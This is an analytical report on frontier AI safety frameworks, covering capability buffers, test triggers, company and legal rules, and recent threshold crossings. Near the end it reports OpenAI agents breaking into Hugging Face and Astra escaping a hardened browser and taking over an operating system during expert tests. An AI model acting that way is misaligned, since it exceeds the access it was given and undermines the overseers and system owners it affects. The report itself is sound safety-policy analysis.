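Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x in effective compute, with tests at every 4x increase. It made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during an evaluation. In the worst case, training uses up 4x of the buffer before the next test, leaving 1.5x. At 10x growth a year, that is about two months of progress, which is enough time to test and respond but leaves no margin for noisy results or better elicitation.

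Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, introduced "early warning evaluations". A model passes one when it might reach a capability threshold (which the company calls a "critical capability level") before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind wanted to be confident that a model would pass before it came within 6x of the critical level, or within three months of progress in fine-tuning. The margin for noise was therefore additional to the 6x. But the interval between tests was also 6x, which used up the whole buffer and left no room for testing, response or later elicitation.

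| Framework | Test interval | Published buffer | Left after a full interval | Buffer under the assumptions above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 6x | 1.5x | 18x |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 6x, plus room for noise | only the room for noise | 27x |

With Anthropic's figures, a model in the standard example could be 3x, or 16 points, past the threshold by the time the new safeguards start.

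This comparison is somewhat unfair, because both companies planned to stop the growth. Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered and the required security was not ready. Google DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Suppose testing takes one month, training stops when the verdict arrives, and elicitation does not improve. A 4x interval then needs a buffer of about 7.5x, close to Anthropic's 6x.

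Anthropic also addressed part of the elicitation problem by counting a model as dangerous if the best known post-training techniques could take it past the threshold for less than 1% of its total training cost. This definition left out techniques not yet discovered, and Anthropic suggested that higher risk levels might need a larger buffer to allow for them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

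The 6x buffer proved hard to measure. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not confidently predict the distance to a threshold. To show that a warning line is 6x below a threshold, a developer has to know how a model at the threshold would score on the warning test before such a model exists.

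### What replaced the 6x buffer

Anthropic dropped the number from its policy the same month because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The company relied instead on informal forecasts and a reasoned argument for each model.

Anthropic's 2025 policy still called for some headroom, in case someone stole a model or fine-tuned it in the months after testing, but gave no figure. A footnote allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of models "just barely below the threshold" to less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards were in place.

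This provision shortens the next interval instead of lowering the warning line. In the standard example, a model *d* points below the threshold can grow by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/10 before it crosses. From a true score of 45%, the usual 4x growth would take it to 65%, while a limit of 1.4x would stop it at 50%. Noise makes the limit much tighter, because a model that scores 45% on 400 tasks could plausibly have a true score of 49%, which leaves room for growth of only about 1.07x. The provision was optional, and the policy let the officer set the size of the limit.

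### Whether growth between tests has a limit

Past trends partly support the assumption of limited growth. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, which was fast but left testers time to anticipate it. Anthropic also thought in 2024 that its rough buffer estimates posed little risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

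Capabilities can grow faster than past trends predict. Software time horizons, for example, now double about every 3.6 months, and a new training method could also produce a sudden jump. If a model gained 20 points at once on top of a normal 4x interval, it would pass through a 6x buffer and end up 14 points past the threshold. An 18x buffer would just contain the gain, leaving almost no margin for the other delays.

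A developer can reply that it controls the interval between tests. If it tests at every 4x increase, faster progress brings the next test forward, and the buffer only has to grow from 18x to 27x when growth speeds up from 10x to 100x a year. With a test every six months, it would have to grow from 14x to 66x. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to test more often or move its warning lines if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

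That reply is adequate when a change of pace shows up over several tests, but not when there is a single leap, which the developer sees only afterwards. A buffer is therefore a sound defence against steady growth, but a weak one against new methods, which can cause such leaps.

### Whether the warning test tracks the danger

Many warning lines use a proxy, an ability that is easier to test than the dangerous one and should appear earlier. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. As a proxy, Anthropic tested whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

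A model that can't finish a day's programming on its own can't do a researcher's job, so Anthropic considered failure on this proxy enough to rule out both thresholds. Passing was much weaker evidence, because the job also requires judgement and longer projects, so it did not trigger the full safeguards. Anthropic would aim to have stronger security ready or nearly ready by the time a model passed, publish an update, and begin testing for the real threshold.

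The proxy gave an early signal, but once models passed it, Anthropic had no comparably objective test for capabilities between the proxy and the threshold. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so the verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues might disagree.

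A proxy can also give no signal if models become dangerous by a route it does not measure. Anthropic said in 2024 that tests fixed in advance might miss emerging risks, or be too cautious compared with the real threshold.

Linking the test to the steps of a real attack reduces this problem. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, researchers studied several high-impact cyberattacks and worked with experts to estimate what each step cost and how much AI might reduce that cost. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $800,000 is spent finding unknown software flaws. A model that makes every other step free saves the attacker only 20%. A warning test built around finding flaws would therefore track the danger far better than an average score across all the steps, though it would still miss an attack that nobody had thought to study.

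### Whether the response fits in the time left

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Anthropic activated its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and later concluded that they were feasible at reasonable cost. Because of the policy, the company had also developed better filters for dangerous content before it needed them.

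Higher levels of protection may take much longer. Anthropic cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. If testing and response took a year instead of two months, the buffer in the standard example would have to be about 120x, or 69 points, which is more than the distance from a score of zero to the threshold.

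A pause would prevent most of that growth, but a developer cannot rely on pausing unless it is willing to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay highly capable models only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may choose to pause in others.

If a safeguard takes a long time to build, the best reply is to build it well before any model reaches the warning line, so that it only needs to be switched on when one does. The two-month allowance is realistic for filters and access controls that already exist, but not for security that still needs research.

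### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has two kinds of threshold below its critical levels. Its alert thresholds are warning lines, set "marginally earlier" than the critical levels to flag that a model might reach one before the next full assessment. Tracked Capability Levels, which the company added in April 2026, mark a lower level of danger. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post they updated for the change, that these levels should help the company find and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

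| Alarm | What it marks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | Risk of significant but not severe harm | Safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a review of the remaining risk |
| Alert threshold | A critical level may be near | A closer assessment and a response plan |
| Critical capability level | Risk of severe harm | Safeguards, a recommended level of security, and a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

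One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. A model reaches this second level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. Doubt alone is therefore enough to start regular reviews of the risk, including the risk from the company's own high-risk uses of the model.

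The lower tier lets the company respond to an early alarm with a modest step instead of its full set of safeguards, and gives it practice before the stakes are highest. But a tracked level is itself a threshold, with its own harm and detection lag. Testers assess how close a model is to it, yet the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have no tracked level, so their first formal alarm is the alert threshold. In the standard example, an alert threshold 5 points below the critical level would give less than two months' warning.

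### The costs of early alarms

A buffer designed for the worst case will usually trigger safeguards too soon. With the 18x buffer, the average wait for the next test uses up one doubling instead of two, and noise seldom matters. The safeguards then start about six months before the model crosses the threshold, or nine and a half months before if elicitation does not improve in the meantime. During those months, the safeguards burden users and the company even though the model does not yet need them.

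Early alarms are also less persuasive to outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, which weakened the case for action across the industry. A warning line inherently has this drawback because it is meant to trigger before anyone can show that a model is dangerous.

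Staff may also learn to dismiss a warning that stays on. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz points out that the model came out only two months after its predecessor and saturated Anthropic's cyber risk tests. At that pace, a company in the standard example would release seven or eight models between the 18x warning line and the threshold. Each would set off the alarm, and each full assessment would correctly find that the model had not crossed the threshold. The alarm would be the same for the last model as for the first, even though the last would be almost at the threshold.

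ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reproduces part of Google's own document, shows that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The newer model was more capable, but the alert threshold could not show how much closer it was to the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards in this area, so this is no evidence that its staff ignored the warning. Reporting each model's estimated distance to the critical level, or adding another threshold closer to it, would restore the missing information.

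A company can also keep an alarm useful by attaching a response that is practical to repeat. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Such a report is far less disruptive than a pause, and the company can start work on it before settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

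Repeated alarms also create pressure to move the warning line, and sometimes moving it is right. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. In 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint for further testing because it had concluded that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards. Keeping the old trigger would have imposed a burden without reducing much risk.

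But a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to reach the same conclusion even when that conclusion is wrong. If a developer with a 42-point buffer raises its warning line by 10 points each time a model crosses it, four increases leave a buffer of only 2 points. Each increase may look reasonable because the model is still below the threshold.

The two companies' rules guard against this to different degrees. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training, confirm that the model was not close to dangerous, and show that the test had created a buffer of more than 6x. Before resuming training, it then had to write new tests and change the published policy with its board's approval. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework lets the company update an alert threshold as part of its response plan if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical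 level. This is quicker and makes it easier to correct a bad test, but outsiders are less able to see whether the company changed the threshold because of new evidence about the danger or because a model had reached it.

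## Trigger rules in company frameworks and in law

A warning line helps only if someone runs the test. Triggers are the rules that require a developer to run a test. They come in five kinds, and most frameworks combine several.

### Five kinds of trigger

A compute-multiple rule requires a test each time effective compute has grown by a set factor, so it limits growth between tests but not the time between them. Under a 4x rule, a model in the standard example can gain at most 20 points before the next test, however fast progress is. But if growth slowed to 2x a year, the next test would be two years away, and a model that had just passed the threshold could stay in use under the old safeguards until then.

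By contrast, a calendar interval limits the wait between tests but not the growth during that wait. With a test every six months, the growth between tests is 17 points if progress is 10x a year and 33 points if it is 100x.

A developer can also run cheap automated tests and begin a full evaluation when the score has risen by a set amount, such as 10 points. This rule limits only the progress that these tests measure. If they measure half of a model's real gain, that gain will be 20 points when the full evaluation begins. If models already score close to 100%, the score can't rise enough to start one. Noise adds further delay because the rule compares two scores, each with its own error. With 400 new tasks in each round, the real gain has to reach 13 points before the measured gain has an 80% chance of reaching 10. With 50 tasks, the real gain has to reach 18.

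Other rules require a test at a particular event, usually a model's release. Suppose a model crosses the threshold during training in January, staff start using it in March, and the company releases it in August. Testing just before release ensures that no customer uses the model untested, but by then the company has had a model past the threshold for seven months. If the rule also covers internal use, the company must test the model by March. Neither version requires testing after release, when better tools can take an unchanged model past the threshold.

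Judgement triggers leave the decision to test to a person or a committee. An officer who notices something worrying can order a test the next morning, much sooner than a fixed rule would require, and can react to dangers that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy. But judgement alone doesn't limit how many months can pass or how many points a model can gain between tests, because no test is required unless someone is worried.

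### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025

Under its first policy, Anthropic would test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned to track effective compute with measures such as loss on a test set. Loss doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining, so the three-month rule covered changes that the 4x rule could miss.

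In the standard example, the three-month rule limits growth between tests to 8 points. Across successive models, the 4x rule would trigger a test before the three-month rule does only if effective compute grew more than 256x a year. Within a large training run, it could do so at a much lower annual growth rate, because a new model can go from its predecessor's level to four times that level in about a month.

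Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered late that a model had passed the next danger level during training, it would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. The company would then investigate the failure and change the policy, for example by testing more often. Anthropic also expected that higher danger levels might require a test at every 2x.

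In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. In the standard example, doubling the interval adds about 4 points to the typical overshoot and 8 to the largest. If the time saved lets the developer replace a 50-task test with a 400-task test, the true score needed for 80% power under the proof-of-danger rule falls by 11 points. This reduction outweighs the added overshoot, but only if the developer's teams spend the time on better tests.

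The October 2024 revision also changed how the 4x rule worked, and the May 2025 version kept both changes. Anthropic would first run automated tests in the areas relevant to each risk, and begin full testing if performance had risen as much as 4x more training compute would have raised it. The rule was now triggered by measured capability, expressed in units of compute. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also use their own judgement to order full testing at any time.

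Anthropic's target of about a month for testing and decision began when a model met one of the two numerical conditions, so someone with access to the company's records could work out the start date without first agreeing on whether the model was dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold the day after a full test, it would wait up to six months for the next test and about another month for the decision, or up to about seven months in total. In the standard example, the model would then be 19 points past the threshold, provided the test detected the crossing.

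Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic decided that a model needed the stronger security standard but had not yet met it, the company would also monitor new models during pretraining and pause training once one became as capable as that model.

### Thirty days from the determination

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version on Anthropic's policy page when the company last updated it on 2 December. In this version, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about its models' capabilities, including test results, and a judgement of overall risk. The version sets no compute multiple and no interval between tests.

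Each report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date may go as long as seven months without a report that covers it. If Anthropic judges a newly released model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

A different deadline applies to models used only inside the company. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the unknown date when the model crosses a threshold or from the date staff begin to use it, which the company knows.

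Suppose a company with a 30-day rule of this kind has internal models that cross the threshold on 1 January, and successive versions keep improving at the standard rate. The table shows what happens if the company makes its determination one, three or six months later.

| Determination | Analysis due | Days since the crossing | Points past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 3 March | 61 | 6 |
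| 1 April | 1 May | 120 | 11 |
| 1 July | 31 July | 211 | 19 |

The company meets its deadline in all three cases because the policy sets no date by which it must make the determination. The regular Risk Reports only partly close this gap, since they have to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has made a similar determination by the time it publishes them.

At a minimum, Anthropic must treat any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risks. This provision is firmer than the rest of the rule because the start of such research has a date, but the company decides what counts as large-scale and fully autonomous. A model that does most of the research while people check its work might not qualify.

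The 30-day rule for internal models does not mention chemical or biological weapons. That omission matters less for known types of weapons, because Anthropic plans to keep its stronger protections permanently.

It is especially hard to determine whether the threshold for automated research has been met. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if AI tools made that progress much faster than it would have been without them. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

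A determination can also come early, because the threshold counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold based on expected future models. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in another filing that in the past it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. The 30-day rule allows both an early warning based on a forecast and a late one based on results.

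### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic's older policies tied each capability threshold to safeguards that the company promised to have in place. When Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026, it gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had passed the thresholds. Government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, so the company could not count on rules that would bind its rivals too. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic had considered defining those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but concluded that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

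GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because a declaration meant expensive safeguards or even a pause. A declaration now requires less of the company, so an early one should be more likely, but it is also less useful than before.

GovAI worries most about the end of the commitment to pause, which it thinks makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts attention from the public and perhaps from regulators, probably more than it would by admitting high risk in a published report and releasing the model anyway. GovAI also fears that other companies will loosen their commitments without adding Anthropic's new reports.

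Some of this criticism also applied to the old policy. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI had also already doubted that the company would pause. It judged that being honest about such limits was better than retaining a promise the company would not keep.

The criticism of self-reporting is harder to answer, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Its current policy requires an outside review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy does not require anyone outside the company to check that conclusion.

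There are two partial remedies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request a review at any time. Anthropic has also gone beyond the minimum by giving METR a private version of its August report and other unpublished data.

Anthropic's three reasons are also stronger against fixed safeguards than against fixed testing dates. An ambiguous result makes it hard to know which safeguards a model needs, but a company can still test every six months, and it doesn't need its competitors' cooperation to do so. The one published objection to a fixed schedule was to the three-month interval, which Anthropic had already addressed by allowing six months.

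A schedule adds little useful evidence when models pass every quick test and the slow studies finish too late to matter, as a defender of the new policy could fairly argue. But a company could still set a date by which it must decide whether it can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and treat an inconclusive answer as a reason for caution. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this. It gave the company a month to decide and required it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold if it was still uncertain.

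### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for a test at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The testing process in its April 2026 framework sets no such intervals. The company does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers.

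For later versions of the model, it checks general benchmarks and other characteristics at the end of a post-training run to see whether capability has risen materially. It compares each new version with the last fully assessed version rather than the previous one, which matters for a company that updates its models often. If five updates each add 3 points, none looks important next to its predecessor, but the fifth is 15 points above the last fully assessed version.

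After a material gain, Google DeepMind must run a new full assessment only if it believes the gain could seriously weaken its case for accepting the risk. If a model in the standard example rose from 30% to 45%, the company might decide that its case still held, even though less than two months of normal progress remained before the threshold. It may run lighter versions of its warning tests to help decide.

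External release is a late trigger for a model that could do harm inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, as well as for release, if a model reaches the framework's levels for automated research or misalignment. However, it does not list the start of internal use as a trigger for a full assessment. Tests may take place throughout development "as appropriate", so detection could come much earlier than release, but this is not guaranteed.

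For automated research, Google DeepMind can also draw evidence from how much AI speeds up its own work, and it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This evidence builds up daily, regardless of the release schedule, though a change in speed takes time to recognise.

OpenAI's first framework, a December 2023 draft, used the smallest multiple of the three companies. It called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the standard example, a 2x rule limits growth between tests to 10 points.

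The second version, from April 2025, replaced the multiple with a list of deployments. The list covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

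That last category covers one way a released model can become more dangerous without new training by its developer. It does not set a maximum time before retesting a model that stays the same while outsiders build better tools. "Substantially" and "significant" also leave room for judgement. Testing an agent before staff begin to use it would shorten the lag considerably, but the company first has to recognise that the agent is a substantial advance.

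### The European code and two state laws

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, or after it becomes known that this will happen. The developer can work out from its training plan when the model will pass the threshold, so there is almost no detection lag. But the number of operations is a weak indicator of what the model can do.

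Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, including its development. These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things. Each company chooses its own numbers, so one might test at every 2x and another at every 10x, which in the standard example would allow 10 and 33 points of growth respectively.

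Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also update their report to the Commission's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. That exception is reasonable if the model's surroundings have not changed either, but less so if outsiders have found better ways to use it.

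The code addresses measurement error more directly than the company frameworks do. It requires signatories to include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It does not set the size of the margin, so a company could choose anything from a few points to the 18x buffer in the earlier example.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the timing of tests almost entirely to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities. A developer that commits in its framework to testing every six months breaks the law if it skips a test, but the law sets no interval for one that commits only to testing when appropriate.

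SB 53 does attach some duties to events. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. The developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases the model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is the closest the law comes to a calendar rule for internal models, but it doesn't require new tests.

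New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not prescribe how often they must test. The clearest difference in timing is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California. Both deadlines depend on the developer becoming aware of the incident. If a model passes a capability threshold without causing harm or evading its controls, that would not normally count as an incident, so neither deadline would apply.

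These laws can still shorten the lag indirectly. They make it harder for a developer to abandon its own schedule quietly, and regular summaries give officials a chance to ask why an assessment is old. But a company that wants a flexible schedule can write one into its framework. The EU code constrains that choice more than the state laws do, because the company must name its trigger points in advance and justify them.

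### Amodei's waiting period

All the rules so far try to shorten the time before detection. A developer can also slow the growth in capability during that time. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would slow this growth in AI that improves AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

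Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, which would add the internal trigger that several current rules lack.

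Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, so progress would continue, but without the new model speeding it up. Suppose effective compute grows 10x a year without the new model's help and would grow 100x a year with it.

| Wait | Growth if the new model helps at once | Growth during the wait | Points avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2x, 2.5 points | 1.1x, 1.3 points | 1.3 |
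| 60 days | 2.1x, 10.9 points | 1.5x, 5.5 points | 5.5 |
| 90 days | 3.1x, 16.4 points | 1.8x, 8.2 points | 8.2 |

The wait also gives evaluators time to finish before the new model affects its successor. Anthropic's 2025 target of a month for testing and decision would take up about half of a 60-day wait. An eight-week laboratory trial would leave only four days to analyse the results, and even 90 days would be tight for studies this slow.

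Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, for each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests but is less than half the month Anthropic used to allow for full testing and a decision.

The wait starts when training ends, which has a definite date. That avoids the weakness of Anthropic's 30-day rule, whose deadline starts only after someone has recognised the risk. However, the proposed law would still need a way to decide which models have significantly greater capabilities. A company that finishes a new model every month might improve effective compute by only 1.2x each time and argue that none of these models needs a wait. After a year, the total gain would be about 9x. Comparing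 each model with the last one that completed a full wait would prevent this, much as Google DeepMind's choice of baseline does for its assessments.

Critics doubt that the proposal would slow AI development enough. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers waiting periods promising but would make them longer. In the project's model, a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

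Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that this proposal would not provide that much time.

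Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Even then, a 14-day wait for each generation would total only 84 days.

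These criticisms are strong if the wait is meant to gain years for safety research. To detect dangerous capabilities, the wait needs to last only as long as a good evaluation and the decision that follows. A 60-day wait could be long enough, even if it postponed superintelligence by only four months. The 14-day wait would probably be too short unless most of the testing took place before training ended.

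A wait restricts only the new model's use in research that improves capabilities, so staff could still use it for other work, and thieves could still steal its weights. If the evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the model will still be used in that research once the wait ends. Amodei's plan would let the government block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable, but officials could use that power only after someone had identified the risk.

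Lifland would rather limit the computation that companies use for AI research. Such a limit would not depend on anyone noticing that a model had crossed a capability threshold, so detection lag would not delay it. Like other limits on raw computation, however, it would not account for better algorithms.

### The rules compared

"No fixed limit" in the table means the rule gives neither a number of months nor a multiple of compute. The noise column also includes other test errors, such as weak elicitation.

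| Rule | Longest wait before a test | Treatment of noise | Internal models | Deadline for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x or 3 months | Early-warning tests with a 6x buffer | Tests during training | Pause training at once if safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4x or 6 months | Doubt counts as a crossing | Covered, even if only stored | Decision ideally within about a month, then prompt action |
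| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed limit; reports every 3 to 6 months | Judged case by case | Covered once judged significantly riskier | Analysis within 30 days of the determination |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x or 3 months of fine-tuning | Margin on top of a 6x buffer | Tests follow training progress | No number of days |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No fixed limit before the first external release | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | Safeguards for high-risk use at some levels | Before release or high-risk internal use |
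| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | Tests on versions tuned to show the worst case | Tests before, during and after training | No release above medium risk after safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed limit before a covered deployment | Internal advisory group weighs the evidence | Agents that substantially advance the frontier | Before release at High, during development at Critical |
| EU code of practice | Set by the company; report updates every 6 months for top models | Safety margin of unstated size | Development included | Before the model goes on the market |
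| California's SB 53 | Set by the company's framework | Left to the framework | Risk summaries every 3 months by default | Left to the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Set by the company's framework | Left to the framework | Left largely to the framework | Left to the framework |
| Amodei's proposal, 2026 | Start of training or internal use | Left open | Covered | No use in capability research for 60 to 90 days |

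## What recent threshold crossings show

Companies usually publish the date they decided that a model had crossed a threshold, or might have, and what they did next. They seldom publish the date the model first had the capability. The table gives the public dates for four cases.

| Case | Model existed or in internal use | Tests | Determination | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra: cyberattacks | In training before 7 August 2026; first internal use undated | Early August 2026 | 7 August: Critical level not ruled out; 1 September: Critical | From 7 August |
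| Claude Mythos Preview: cyberattacks | Early checkpoint, undated | Undated, before release | 7 April 2026: "leap" in hacking skill announced | Restricted release from 7 April |
| Claude Opus 4: chemical and biological weapons | Undated, before release | Undated, before release | 22 May 2025: crossing not ruled out | 22 May 2025 |
| Anthropic's models: automated AI research | Depends on the definition | Repeated assessments | November 2026, based on expected models | Sabotage-risk reports, promised before the determination |

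### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability in the first days of August 2026. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the news. OpenAI took days to test and decide, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month.

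By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

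OpenAI acted on 7 August because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, while a company that waited for proof of danger would have acted on 1 September. The 25 days between the two announcements are a rare real-world measurement of the gap between the two burden-of-proof rules. In the standard example, 25 days of normal growth add 2.3 points.

OpenAI has not said when an Astra checkpoint first had these skills. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for internal use but doesn't give the date that use began. We know training started before the August tests because OpenAI paused some of it after a separate incident in July. In that incident, OpenAI agents that did not include Astra broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

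If Astra crossed the threshold just before the tests, the lag was a few days. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, one level below Critical. If Astra crossed after that release, the lag was at most 37 days, or about 3 points in the standard example. But the rating applied only to Sol, and an Astra checkpoint in training at the time could already have been more capable than Sol. In that case, the published dates set no upper limit on the lag.

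The missing date matters because the framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and some of them started only with the determination. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Staff could therefore have used a model that had passed the threshold, with tools but without the full monitoring, for a period that nobody outside the company can calculate.

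Other parts of the response were early, but for an unrelated reason. The Hugging Face attack in July had already led OpenAI to pause some frontier training for two weeks and tighten its network controls. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting for the new security controls. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. These delays probably slowed capability growth around the time of detection, which would have reduced the overshoot.

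### The UK institute's network tests

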